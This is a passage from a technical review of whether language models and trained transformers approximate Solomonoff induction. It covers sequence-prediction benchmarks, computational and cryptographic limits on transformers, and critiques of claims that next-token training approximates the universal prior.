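It also contains many sequences with misleading beginnings. Ganeshan searched 20,000 of its sequences for recurrences. In 1,887 of them, a recurrence fitted some beginning of the sequence, but none fitted the first 30 terms. About 90% of these 1,887 sequences had at least 40 terms available and still fitted no recurrence when Ganeshan used every term.

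Ganeshan then gave three models the first 20 terms of each of 60 sequences. The models had to give the next three terms, a formula if they had one, and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and say whether they recognized the sequence. An answer was correct only if all three terms were right, and a confident error was a wrong answer with a rating of at least 4. Each easy sequence follows a single recurrence throughout, so a program that searches for recurrences can continue it. In the hard sequences, a recurrence fits only the beginning. In a third group, which the paper analyzes much less, the first recurrence fails but a longer one fits, as with the circle sequence.

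| Model | Correct, easy and recognized | Correct, easy and not recognized | Confident errors, easy | Confident errors, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 11 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 19 |

Ganeshan had predicted that the models would invent formulas for the hard sequences, but in 65% to 95% of cases they answered that they had found none. All three models made more confident errors on the easy sequences. Ganeshan concludes that the models were retrieving familiar sequences and that benchmarks based on the OEIS substantially measure memorization.

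The results for Llama support the first part of this conclusion, since it answered correctly only on sequences it recognized. But retrieval does not explain its confident errors. It was wrong on only one of the sequences it recognized, so at least 12 of its 13 confident errors were on sequences it did not recognize. It may have extended a plausible but wrong rule, or found the right rule and made an arithmetic mistake. Recognition made no clear difference for GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered four of the seven sequences it did not recognize, so the evidence for memorization varies a lot between models.

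These results come from one researcher's small sample, and a model's report of whether it recognizes a sequence may be unreliable. The difficulty measure is also narrower than program length. For example, no recurrence in Ganeshan's class generates the prime numbers, but a short program can print them.

### Writing code for a known definition

Testing models on new sequences controls for recall more directly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) used 500 of the oldest OEIS sequences and 500 added after July 2024. Half of each set was labelled "easy" in the OEIS and half "hard". The models had to write Python code that calculates the terms within a time limit, without a lookup table. GPT-4o checked the code for lookup tables and agreed with a human judge in 95% of cases.

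With a limit of four seconds, the code was right for every tested term on these shares of the sequences:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.8% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.8% | 4.4% |
| o3 | 68.4% | 4.4% |

The figures for GPT-4o and o3 are for the new sequences. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5, which generate a chain of thought before answering, did much better than GPT-4o on easy sequences. All three, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed on nearly all the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used lookup tables on 22% of the hard sequences, while GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year after the July 2024 cutoff, so their training data may have included sequences that were new to the older models.

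These scores are weak evidence about induction, because the model receives OEIS definitions and comments that describe each sequence. Its task is mainly to turn a description into efficient code. For one sequence about primes, Llama 405B's code was correct but too slow, while o3's code saved time by storing the primes it had already found. The hard set also includes problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, so even perfect induction would not guarantee a high score.

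### Finding the program from the data

Two other benchmarks test whether models can compress data by finding the pattern themselves. SuperARC, which Zenil and Ozelim helped create, defines intelligence as repeatedly condensing information to reveal deeper patterns. *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, from King's College London, reports that models such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Qwen tend to stay at similar levels and are far from general intelligence. The claim about general intelligence depends on accepting the benchmark's definition of intelligence. For Solomonoff induction, a low score would be evidence only that the models compress these sequences poorly.

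The other benchmark is *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a sequence of bytes, written as numbers from 0 to 255, and must write the shortest program that prints it. Running the program shows whether it prints the sequence. If it does, its length is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity in that programming language.

One of their examples shows the difference between predicting a sequence and writing a program for it. The sequence has 74 numbers. The first 22 are arbitrary, the next 45 form three runs that rise in steps of 3, 1, and 5, and the last seven repeat earlier numbers. Stored directly, the sequence takes 592 bits, and the standard compressor gzip makes it longer. Encoding it with a language model's probabilities takes 416 bits, and a program in the researchers' own programming language takes 320.

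The program uses 181 bits to list the arbitrary numbers, 21 to 24 bits for each run, 23 for the repeated part, and 47 to join the parts. The language model's loss falls as it adapts to each pattern and rises sharply when the pattern changes. Its loss is 2 bits on the last number of the first run, 11 bits on the jump to the next run, and 0.04 bits on the last repeated number.

The arbitrary numbers may account for much of the difference. The language model used 11.8 and 10.8 bits to encode the first two, although uniform guessing would use only 8 bits each. If the other 20 were similar, the model used about 250 bits on numbers that the program lists in 181. Neither total is complete, because the model's total excludes the model itself and the program's total excludes the software that runs it. The researchers' programming language also has built-in commands for rising runs and for joining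 sequences, both of which this example needs.

In the tests, a program that prints the wrong sequence is scored as no compression, at the original length plus one bit. If a model's programs are half as long as the data on 60% of the sequences and wrong on the rest, its average compressed size is about 70% of the original. The natural data were speech, Wikipedia text, and human DNA, mostly in sequences of 128 bytes. The researchers also generated sequences by running random programs in a programming language of their own.

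| Model | Wrong programs, natural data | Wrong programs, generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% | About 66% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 45% or 55% (the paper gives both) |

A model can always produce a correct answer by writing a program that simply lists the input. Some of the models' programs were too simple to reproduce the data, and others repeated the input in overcomplicated ways. The models therefore had difficulty partly in checking what their own code would print. Letting them run the code and use the result helped only modestly. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may make far fewer of these errors.

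A model can fail this test and still predict well. It can give the right continuation a high probability without being able to write the rule as code, and the predictions of an exact Bayesian mixture would not show which program had the most weight. For the natural data, nobody knows how short the best program is, and 128 bytes of speech may have no program much shorter than the data.

Yoran and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a million pairs of programs and their outputs. On new generated sequences, it did over 40% better than the best prompted models and compressed the sequences better than gzip or a method using a language model's probabilities. Its advantage carried over only partly to real data, and every model did badly on long sequences. The programs in its training data could not use recursion and were written in a language that is not universal, so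 even perfect training would not have taught the model to search all programs. As with the networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs, performance on the training distribution was a poor predictor of performance outside it.

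## Computational limits on transformers as universal predictors

A model can score badly on a sequence because of an unfamiliar format, too little training, or a prior that differs from the test's. More training or a better prompt could fix any of these. Theorems about computation establish other limits that training cannot remove, though these limits vary widely in how much they restrict a practical network.

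### The sequence a predictor cannot learn

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, which we can construct by repeatedly appending the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or a 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then incurs a log loss of at least 1 bit on every symbol. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the original version of this diagonal argument in 1963, as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning.

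Applied to Laplace's rule, the recipe produces the very simple sequence 010101.... The rule starts with equal probabilities, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 1. The counts are now equal again, so the third bit is 0, and the pattern repeats. Laplace's rule loses 11.4 bits on the first ten symbols, compared with 10 bits for guessing, and it never improves on guessing.

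The sequence is simple because the predictor is simple. A program that prints the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short loop that runs it and outputs the less probable bit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) states as a lemma that the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor.

For a large network, the same program would have to contain or reconstruct all the parameters. The largest transformer that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random programs has 4.7 million parameters, or about 75 million bits at 16 bits each. A sequence whose shortest program was close to that long would have almost no weight in the universal prior. The diagonal argument therefore rules out perfect universality, but it is no reason to expect failures on simple data.

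### Why a general predictor must be complex

Legg showed that no short program can learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity, even with unlimited time and data. He counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

In the proof, the predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above n. The sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity cannot be much below n.

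Legg also shows that little more than n bits is enough. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict the symbol after the first k, it runs all these programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose output matches the data and uses that program's next symbol. Without h, the predictor could never determine whether a program that wasn't printing was about to print something. For n = 100, storing h takes about 114 bits, but the search covers up to 2¹⁰¹ programs, and nobody knows how to calculate h in general.

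The theorem concerns learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some complex sequences. If a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits.

The complexity in the theorem is the length of the network's shortest description, and parameter count is a poor guide to that, so a network with more parameters is not necessarily more nearly universal. Suppose a network is trained only on random programs drawn with a pseudorandom generator. Anyone with the software and the seed can reconstruct the trained network. If these take up a million bits, the network's complexity is at most about a million bits, even if it has a hundred billion parameters, and it will fail to predict some sequence of roughly that complexity. High complexity is necessary for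 generality but does not guarantee it. A model trained on the internet presumably has a much longer shortest description, but the extra bits describe human writing and need not help it learn arbitrary programs.

### Short programs whose output looks random

Cryptography gives a more troubling limit, because it applies to sequences with short programs. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern encryption depends on the assumption that they do.

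Suppose the generator's code takes 2,000 bits and the seed has 128. Each possible output then has a program of about 2,128 bits, so Solomonoff induction loses at most about 2,128 bits in total, even over a million symbols. A Bayesian predictor that already had the code would lose at most 128 bits. It would have to guess at first, but after somewhat more than 128 symbols, usually only one seed would still fit, and it could predict the rest of the sequence with near certainty.

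An efficient predictor that does not have the seed loses about 1 bit on each symbol, or about a million bits in total. If it did noticeably better, it could be used to tell the generator's output from coin flips. For example, a predictor that was right 51% of the time would get 510,000 of a million symbols right. On real coin flips, it would get about 500,000 right, with a standard deviation of 500. A difference that large would contradict the assumption that the generator is secure.

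The exact Bayesian can succeed because it checks all 2¹²⁸ seeds, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. More training doesn't help a network avoid this search, because each sequence uses a new random seed. The network could memorize particular seeds, but there are far too many for this to matter.

Pseudorandom sources therefore violate the realizability condition of the meta-training theorem for any network of practical size. The resulting increase in average loss depends on how common these sources are. If 1% of the training sequences were 2,048-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator, the network's average loss would exceed the mixture's by about 19 bits per sequence. Under the universal prior, the generator's weight is around 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so its effect on the average is negligible, as with the rare sources that Li and Teng studied.

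### The link between prediction and compression

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys recent work on when universal prediction can be efficient. In the survey's extrapolation task, an unknown randomized program of at most s bits runs for at most t steps and prints m blocks of symbols. A predictor receives the blocks printed so far and must produce the next one with nearly the right probabilities. Its probability for any event must be within ε of the true value, except at a fraction δ of the positions.

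Without a limit on the predictor's running time, Solomonoff induction solves this task. Its total KL divergence from the source is of order s bits, so the average per block is of order s/m. At most a fraction δ of the positions can have a divergence more than 1/δ times the average. Pinsker's inequality bounds the error in the probabilities by a multiple of the square root of the divergence, so the error at the remaining positions is at most ε once m is of order s/(ε²δ). For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both 0.1, this is around a million blocks.

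If an algorithm could do this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of s, t, m, and the other quantities, one-way functions would not exist. These functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Goldberg and colleagues show that much weaker abilities would also rule out one-way functions. One such ability is predicting an unknown function's outputs slightly better than chance from examples, when efficient random processes generate both the function and its inputs. A learner that could do this could distinguish a keyed cryptographic function from a truly random one.

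The impossibility results do not conflict with the success of machine learning, because they concern learners that work for every efficiently computable function, and nobody has shown that deployed systems do. Human text contains some cryptographic material, such as hashes, but most text presumably comes from sources that are much easier to predict.

Prediction is also linked to meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to measure complexity, for instance to decide whether a string has a program of at most s bits that prints it within t steps. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved that an efficient method for estimating this kind of time-bounded complexity would make extrapolation efficient. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such method exists, so a network can't have a general ability to recognize compressible strings, even if they have short, fast programs.

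The main obstacle to prediction is conditioning on the observed data. Sampling from a time-bounded universal prior is easy because it only requires running a random program, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did millions of times. Prediction requires samples that continue an observed sequence, and almost no random program prints a given long sequence. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) relies on approximate samples from the universal distribution, which are feasible, and notes that an efficient sampler for continuations is impossible under cryptographic assumptions. Training a network on the outputs of random programs is an attempt to learn to sample continuations from samples of the prior, so it can succeed only partly once the programs have enough time to run a secure pseudorandom generator.

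Hirahara and Nanashima's proof works around part of this difficulty by dividing the sequence into sections. Their predictor gives the candidate programs all completed sections as input and conditions only on the symbols of the current section. This keeps the running time manageable, but each new section adds some loss, which the method spreads over many symbols. The general version of the result also needs far more data than Solomonoff induction. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it requires s/(ε⁶δ⁵) symbols for a source that prints single bits, which in the earlier example is 10¹⁴ instead of a million. It is an open problem whether an efficient method could match the smaller number.

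Another of their results applies to individual sources and needs no cryptographic assumption. At a fixed level of accuracy, a source can be predicted efficiently exactly when its output compresses well one short block at a time. Each block must have a short description by an efficient program that receives the previous blocks as input, and the average total length of the descriptions must be close to the entropy of the source. The output of a pseudorandom generator fails this condition. Its entropy is only 128 bits, but no efficient program can use the earlier blocks to shorten the description of the next one. This criterion is more useful for language models than program length because it separates patterns that are short to state from those that a fast predictor can use.

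### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer predicts each token in a single pass through its layers, which takes far less computation than "polynomial time" allows. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what this implies for transformers with a fixed number of layers. Their internal numbers have a precision of order log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to count positions or point to one of them.

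They proved that such transformers can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of functions computable by circuits whose depth is fixed and whose number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT, and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The proof converts the transformer into such a circuit. Attention mostly adds up short numbers from many positions, which majority gates can do in a few steps, so each layer becomes a fixed number of circuit levels, and so does the whole network.

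TC⁰ is powerful enough for counting, sorting, and multiplying and dividing large numbers. The tasks that seem to lie outside it have many steps that each depend on the last. A standard example is finding the final arrangement of five cups in a row after following a list of n instructions, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last cup to the front".

A recurrent network could do this by storing the current arrangement and updating it after each instruction. There are only 120 arrangements, so 7 bits of memory are enough. A circuit can save time by working in parallel, combining neighboring instructions into single rearrangements, then combining those in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions, and each doubling of the list adds another round. The circuit's depth therefore grows with the length of the input, which TC⁰ does not allow.

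David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. If some fixed-depth transformer solved it for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal, but nobody has disproved it. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is this hard. With two cups, for instance, counting the swaps and checking whether the total is odd is enough.

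A short program can generate random instructions followed by the resulting arrangement, so Solomonoff induction would learn to predict the arrangement with a small total loss. The arrangement, unlike a pseudorandom sequence, is also easy for an ordinary computer to predict, so this example shows a restriction that comes from the transformer's architecture alone.

The restriction is weaker in practice because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For a million instructions, the pairwise method takes 20 rounds, and many large models have more than 20 layers. This result does not guarantee that training will find the pairwise method.

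### Chain of thought and additional depth

Predicting the next arrangement is easy for a shallow network if the source prints the new arrangement after every instruction, because each one then depends only on the previous arrangement and the latest instruction. A model can do the same for itself with a chain of thought. It writes down each intermediate arrangement and reads it back as input, so the number of consecutive steps it can carry out no longer depends on its number of layers.

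In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much this adds, for transformers with slightly modified normalization:

| Intermediate steps, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognize, including the cup problem |
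| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Enough intermediate steps remove the limit from fixed depth, but the cryptographic limit remains because polynomial time is not enough to search through all seeds of a secure generator as the seeds get longer.

Chain of thought also fits poorly with the definition of a sequential predictor. During pretraining, the model has to give its probabilities for the next token of a document in a single forward pass, without writing out intermediate reasoning. A model could write out its reasoning before giving each probability, but the pretraining loss does not measure how well it predicts that way.

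Two 2025 papers by Merrill and Sabharwal examine alternatives that work in parallel. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that transformers whose depth grows with log n can recognize everything a finite-state machine can and determine whether a path connects two points in a network. Adding depth is much more efficient than adding width or intermediate steps. In the paper's experiments, the depth needed for successful training on finite-state tasks closely matched the theory, so training found solutions that the theory allows, at least in this case.

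*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* considers transformers that use blank tokens as extra room for calculation and can pass repeatedly through the same layers. With polynomially many blank tokens and no repetition, an idealized transformer computes exactly the functions in a standard version of TC⁰. If it can also repeat its layers a number of times proportional to log n, it can solve the problems in the corresponding class of logarithmic-depth circuits, including the cup problem. A theorem about the limits of a single pass therefore does not apply to a system that can loop or reason at length.

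### What training finds

A network may be able to represent a solution without learning it. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, each assigned to a level of the hierarchy. Regular tasks need only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free tasks need a stack, which retrieves the most recently stored item first, and context-sensitive tasks need more flexible storage. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 500.

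A task's level in the Chomsky hierarchy predicted fairly well which architectures would succeed on the longer sequences. Simple recurrent networks handled regular tasks, and LSTMs could also handle some tasks that require counting. Only networks with an added stack or memory tape generalized on the context-free and context-sensitive tasks that need such storage. Transformers failed even on parity, the regular task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. Many of the networks that failed had fitted their training data perfectly.

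The failure on parity cannot be due to a lack of expressive power, because parity is in TC⁰. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives a hand-constructed transformer that solves it for strings of any length. Training evidently favored a different solution that worked only up to 40 symbols. For Solomonoff induction, this is more worrying than a lack of expressive power, since parity has a very short program and a few examples should be enough to identify it.

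Later work improved on these results, mostly by changing how transformers represent position. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss and colleagues gave each training sequence position signals chosen at random from a much larger range and kept in increasing order. A 40-symbol sequence might contain signals for positions 7, 31, and 1,206. The network had therefore already trained on signals for high positions when it was tested on longer sequences. Accuracy on the same 15 tasks rose by an average of 12%, though many errors remained.

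The largest gains have been in addition. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish and colleagues, 2024) added a signal for each digit's place within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best models added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept a standard architecture and changed the training. In each round, the model solved slightly longer problems and was then trained on a filtered set of its own answers, progressing from 10-digit to 100-digit addition.

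These methods show that transformers can overcome the 2022 failures. They are weaker evidence for general-purpose induction, because a universal predictor would have to find the right rule from the sequence alone, whatever the task. A signal for a digit's place builds in knowledge of how addition works, and the self-improvement method needs someone to supply problems in order of difficulty. In a 2024 study of addition, Zhou and colleagues reached 2.5 times the training length, but their results varied greatly with the random starting parameters and the order of the training data.

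### Whether different approximations agree

No network can be fully universal, so the claim that one approximates Solomonoff induction needs some other justification. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defenses of the theory undermine each other. When critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, defenders point out that any two universal priors differ by at most a constant factor, so by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins their predictions almost surely converge as the data grow. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, defenders point to computable approximations.

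Computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions. By the diagonal argument, each gives zero probability to some infinite computable sequence, but different approximations can exclude different sequences. For example, Laplace's rule gives zero probability to endless alternation, while a mixture with half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on alternation gives it a probability of 1/2. After ten alternating bits, the mixture gives the correct next bit a probability of 0.9998, while Laplace's rule gives it 1/2. The gap widens with more data. Neth cites a general result by Nielsen and Stewart. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event to which another gives zero probability, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

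Admitting only approximations that exclude the same sequences would rule out certain computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was adopted to avoid such assumptions. One could also reply that the approximations are only tools for calculating the probabilities of an ideal prior, so their disagreements do not matter. But that ideal prior is uncomputable, and Neth doubts that any physical system can have such a prior. The doubt seems especially strong for a neural network, whose only probabilities are those its parameters produce.

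More computation also does not guarantee a prediction closer to the ideal at any given stage. Estimates of M(x) only improve as a computer runs more programs for longer, but a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates. Both rise at uneven rates, so the ratio can move away from its limit as well as towards it. Sterkenburg proves that no computable procedure can approach the ideal predictions steadily from below.

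A defender can respond by comparing networks to a bounded ideal on a stated machine, such as the length- and time-limited mixture that Grau-Moya and colleagues defined, instead of the uncomputable prior. This mixture keeps the regret bound for every program within its limits. The total log losses of two such mixtures on different machines also differ by at most a constant if each includes the other as a hypothesis with positive weight, but two mixtures with the same limits would generally run too slowly to include each other. The defender gives up universality in exchange for a standard that a network can either meet or fail to meet.

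The comparison with Solomonoff induction works better if the mixture consists of predictors rather than sources. Sterkenburg distinguishes between a reliable predictor, which converges on the truth for every computable source, and an optimal one, which does about as well as any available predictor. No efficient predictor can be reliable, even for short and fast sources, because it can't predict the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. But it can still be nearly optimal among efficient predictors, since the others fail on that output too.

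A mixture over all predictors of at most L bits that take at most s steps per symbol has a regret of at most about L bits relative to each of them. Running the mixture directly requires running every member, which could be around a billion predictors for L = 30, so the mixture exceeds the limit of s steps per symbol. A trained transformer runs much faster, but no theorem bounds its regret relative to such a mixture, so researchers would have to measure it.

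## The claim that next-token training approximates the universal prior

A network that cannot be fully universal might still favor short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that ordinary training produces this preference, because lowering the loss on the next token amounts to shortening a program. The paper claims to prove that training approximates the universal prior and that the trained model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. The programs it constructs are legitimate, but the step from those programs to the universal prior rests on an assumption.

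### Turning a model into a program

For any text x, Wan and Mei build a program from four parts:

1. The language model, meaning its parameters and the software that runs it.
2. The number of tokens in x.
3. A code for x, which arithmetic coding produces from the model's probabilities.
4. A random seed.

The program decodes x and then uses the seed to sample a continuation. Its output therefore begins with x, so the program contributes a term to the sum that defines the universal prior M(x).

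Suppose x has 1,000 tokens and the model's average loss is 2 bits per token. The code for x then takes about 2,000 bits, and the token count, the seed, and a marker for the code's length add about 40. If further training lowers the loss to 1.8 bits per token, the program becomes 200 bits shorter and its weight rises by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the model. The smallest models Wan and Mei tested have 3 billion parameters, or 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, whereas listing 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes under 17,000 bits. Wan and Mei avoid counting the model's bits by building the finished model into the universal machine. This is mathematically valid, but it means choosing the machine after training. The result is about a universal prior chosen to contain the language model, and Sterkenburg objected to this kind of choice.

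The argument works better for the training data as a whole. Encoding a trillion tokens at a loss of 2 bits per token saves over 14 trillion bits compared with listing them, and including the model's parameters adds back only 48 billion. Training then does find a shorter description of its data. The prequential coding that Elmoznino and colleagues used could avoid listing the parameters, because the program could contain the training software and train the network while decoding. Either way, the result is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the training data. It doesn't show that the description is close to the shortest, or that the model weights alternative programs by their length.

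### The step to the universal prior

Wan and Mei add up the weights of their programs over all seeds s to obtain a surrogate prior:

M̄(x) = Σₛ 2^(−length of the program for x and s)

M̄(x) cannot exceed M(x) on the machine with the model built in, because M(x) also counts every other program whose output begins with x. Lower loss on x raises M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that M̄ approaches M as the loss falls, but Zenil and colleagues point out that a lower bound can stop rising while it is still far below M(x).

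For example, the universal prior M assigns a million symbols of a pseudorandom generator's output a probability of at least about 2⁻²¹²⁸. An efficient network without the seed assigns them a probability M̄ of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, however long it trains.

Lower average loss in training also doesn't mean lower loss on every text. The small transformer that Delétang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia made image files more than twice as large, while uniform guessing would have left their size unchanged. Training on text evidently made M̄ much smaller for images than it would be under uniform guessing.

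For their second result, on prediction, Wan and Mei divide M̄ for the text with one more token by M̄ for the text so far. They show that this ratio is approximately the model's probability for that token, times a factor that is the same for all tokens and can be removed by rescaling. They then treat the ratio as an approximation of M's prediction.

The first part of this argument works for any predictor, whether or not it has learned anything. If the built-in model guessed uniformly, for example, M̄ would predict uniformly too. The link to Solomonoff induction therefore depends entirely on the assumption that M̄ is close to M. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's work states this assumption explicitly.

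The two priors would also have to be very close to give similar predictions. Suppose M gives the text so far a probability of 0.010 and the same text followed by a 1 a probability of 0.009, while M̄ gives them 0.008 and 0.004. M̄ is within a factor of 2.25 of M both times, but M predicts a 1 with probability 0.9 and M̄ with probability 0.5. The assumption must also fail for some sequences. On the diagonal sequence built from the model's predictions, the probability M̄ assigns at least halves with every symbol, while the probability M assigns stays above a fixed positive value. The assumption could still hold for ordinary text, but that would need separate evidence.

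### Choosing low-confidence examples

Wan and Mei also use the theory to recommend which labeled examples to include in a prompt for a classification task. They propose choosing the examples whose correct label the model considers least likely, adding one at a time and recalculating the model's confidence after each addition. They compared this with choosing the highest-confidence examples, using ten examples per prompt. The tasks were detecting spam in text messages, recognizing six emotions, and sorting news into four categories. The table shows the accuracy in percent with high-confidence examples, then with low-confidence ones.

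| Model | Spam | Emotions | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 76.6, 90.1 | 55.2, 56.0 | 71.4, 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.7, 94.6 | 57.6, 57.7 | 77.1, 80.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.9, 73.2 | 36.4, 41.9 | 46.0, 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2, 85.6 | 53.0, 53.2 | 74.5, 76.9 |

Low-confidence examples did better than high-confidence ones in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 5.4 percentage points for the two smaller models and 1.4 for the two larger ones. Without a comparison to randomly chosen examples, it is unclear whether low-confidence examples help or high-confidence examples are unusually uninformative, since ten messages that the model already classifies with near certainty may add very little.

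The recommendation also doesn't follow from the theory. Solomonoff's bound limits the total error on data that come from the source, and choosing surprising data breaks that condition. For example, suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. If someone picks tosses from a long record so that each is the result to which Laplace's rule currently gives the lower probability, heads and tails will alternate, and the rule will estimate the probability of heads as roughly one half. This kind of error is less of a risk in classification, where each label comes with a message that helps to explain it, but the model would also give very low confidence to a wrong label, so the method could select mislabeled messages. The experiment supports a useful rule of thumb about prompts but provides little evidence about the universal prior.

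### Looser versions of the claim

Others have made the comparison without claiming a proof. In OpenAI's April 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, one of its researchers said that pretraining resembles Solomonoff induction. Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed several hypotheses along these lines in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*. One is that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other predictors do. Another is that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, approximates it during training, with the whole training set as the observed sequence.

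Young and Witbrock support this claim by pointing out that neural networks can emulate any Turing machine, in one construction with only 1,058 neurons. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a randomly initialized network contains small subnetworks that could learn a task well if trained on their own. They suggest that a random network may contain something close to every program, and that training may give more influence to the useful ones, much as a Bayesian update would.

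This is a large extrapolation. The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that learn well after further training, and it doesn't imply that these subnetworks include arbitrary programs. Networks also usually need numbers of unlimited precision to emulate arbitrary Turing machines, as Young and Witbrock acknowledge.

They also suggest that a network could represent a mixture of programs by averaging the parameters of networks that emulate them. This fails in general, because a Bayesian mixture averages predictions, and averaging parameters can give a different result. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging the two settings gives a = b = 0, and the network then always returns 0.

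Young and Witbrock devote a section to evidence against their proposal, including transformers' poor results on longer sequences and on harder formal languages. They consider that transformers may instead resemble mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite-state automata, which would fit those results better. Such a model could be Bayesian and prefer simplicity without coming close to universal induction.

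### What the loss function leaves open

Zenil and colleagues have a more basic objection to the whole approach. A model minimizes expected log loss (cross-entropy) by reproducing the training distribution, whatever that is. Computing this loss does not involve listing programs or weighting them by length, so low loss alone does not make a model a Solomonoff predictor.

They apply the same reasoning to the selection of training data. Suppose 10% of the documents contain program code and developers make each of these three times as common relative to the rest. Code then makes up 25% of the training distribution, and the best model reproduces this proportion, which comes from the developers' choice rather than from the loss function. If the data, architecture, and objective stay the same, more computation only brings the model closer to the same optimum.

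This refutes the claim that minimizing log loss is enough to produce the universal prior, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack a preference for short programs. Solomonoff induction is usually scored by log loss, and so are Laplace's rule and a table of memorized sentences. Something other than the score must therefore determine how a predictor handles data it has never encountered. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, and they treat Wan and Mei's construction as an addition to the loss function that doesn't contradict their argument.

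Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example of how much a perfect fit leaves open. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. The training data show that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8, and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, or about 288 quintillion, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values for an input of 0. Returning the input unchanged fits, and it predicts 0. So does the remainder after dividing

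x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

by 19, which predicts 9. Both have zero training loss. A learner that gave all the functions equal weight would learn nothing about the input 0, however well it fitted the data.

This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier problems doesn't help unless the learner already favors some relationships between problems over others, since learning from those problems is itself a learning problem. Evolution doesn't avoid this problem, because selection can only change the proportions of creatures already present or produced by mutation.

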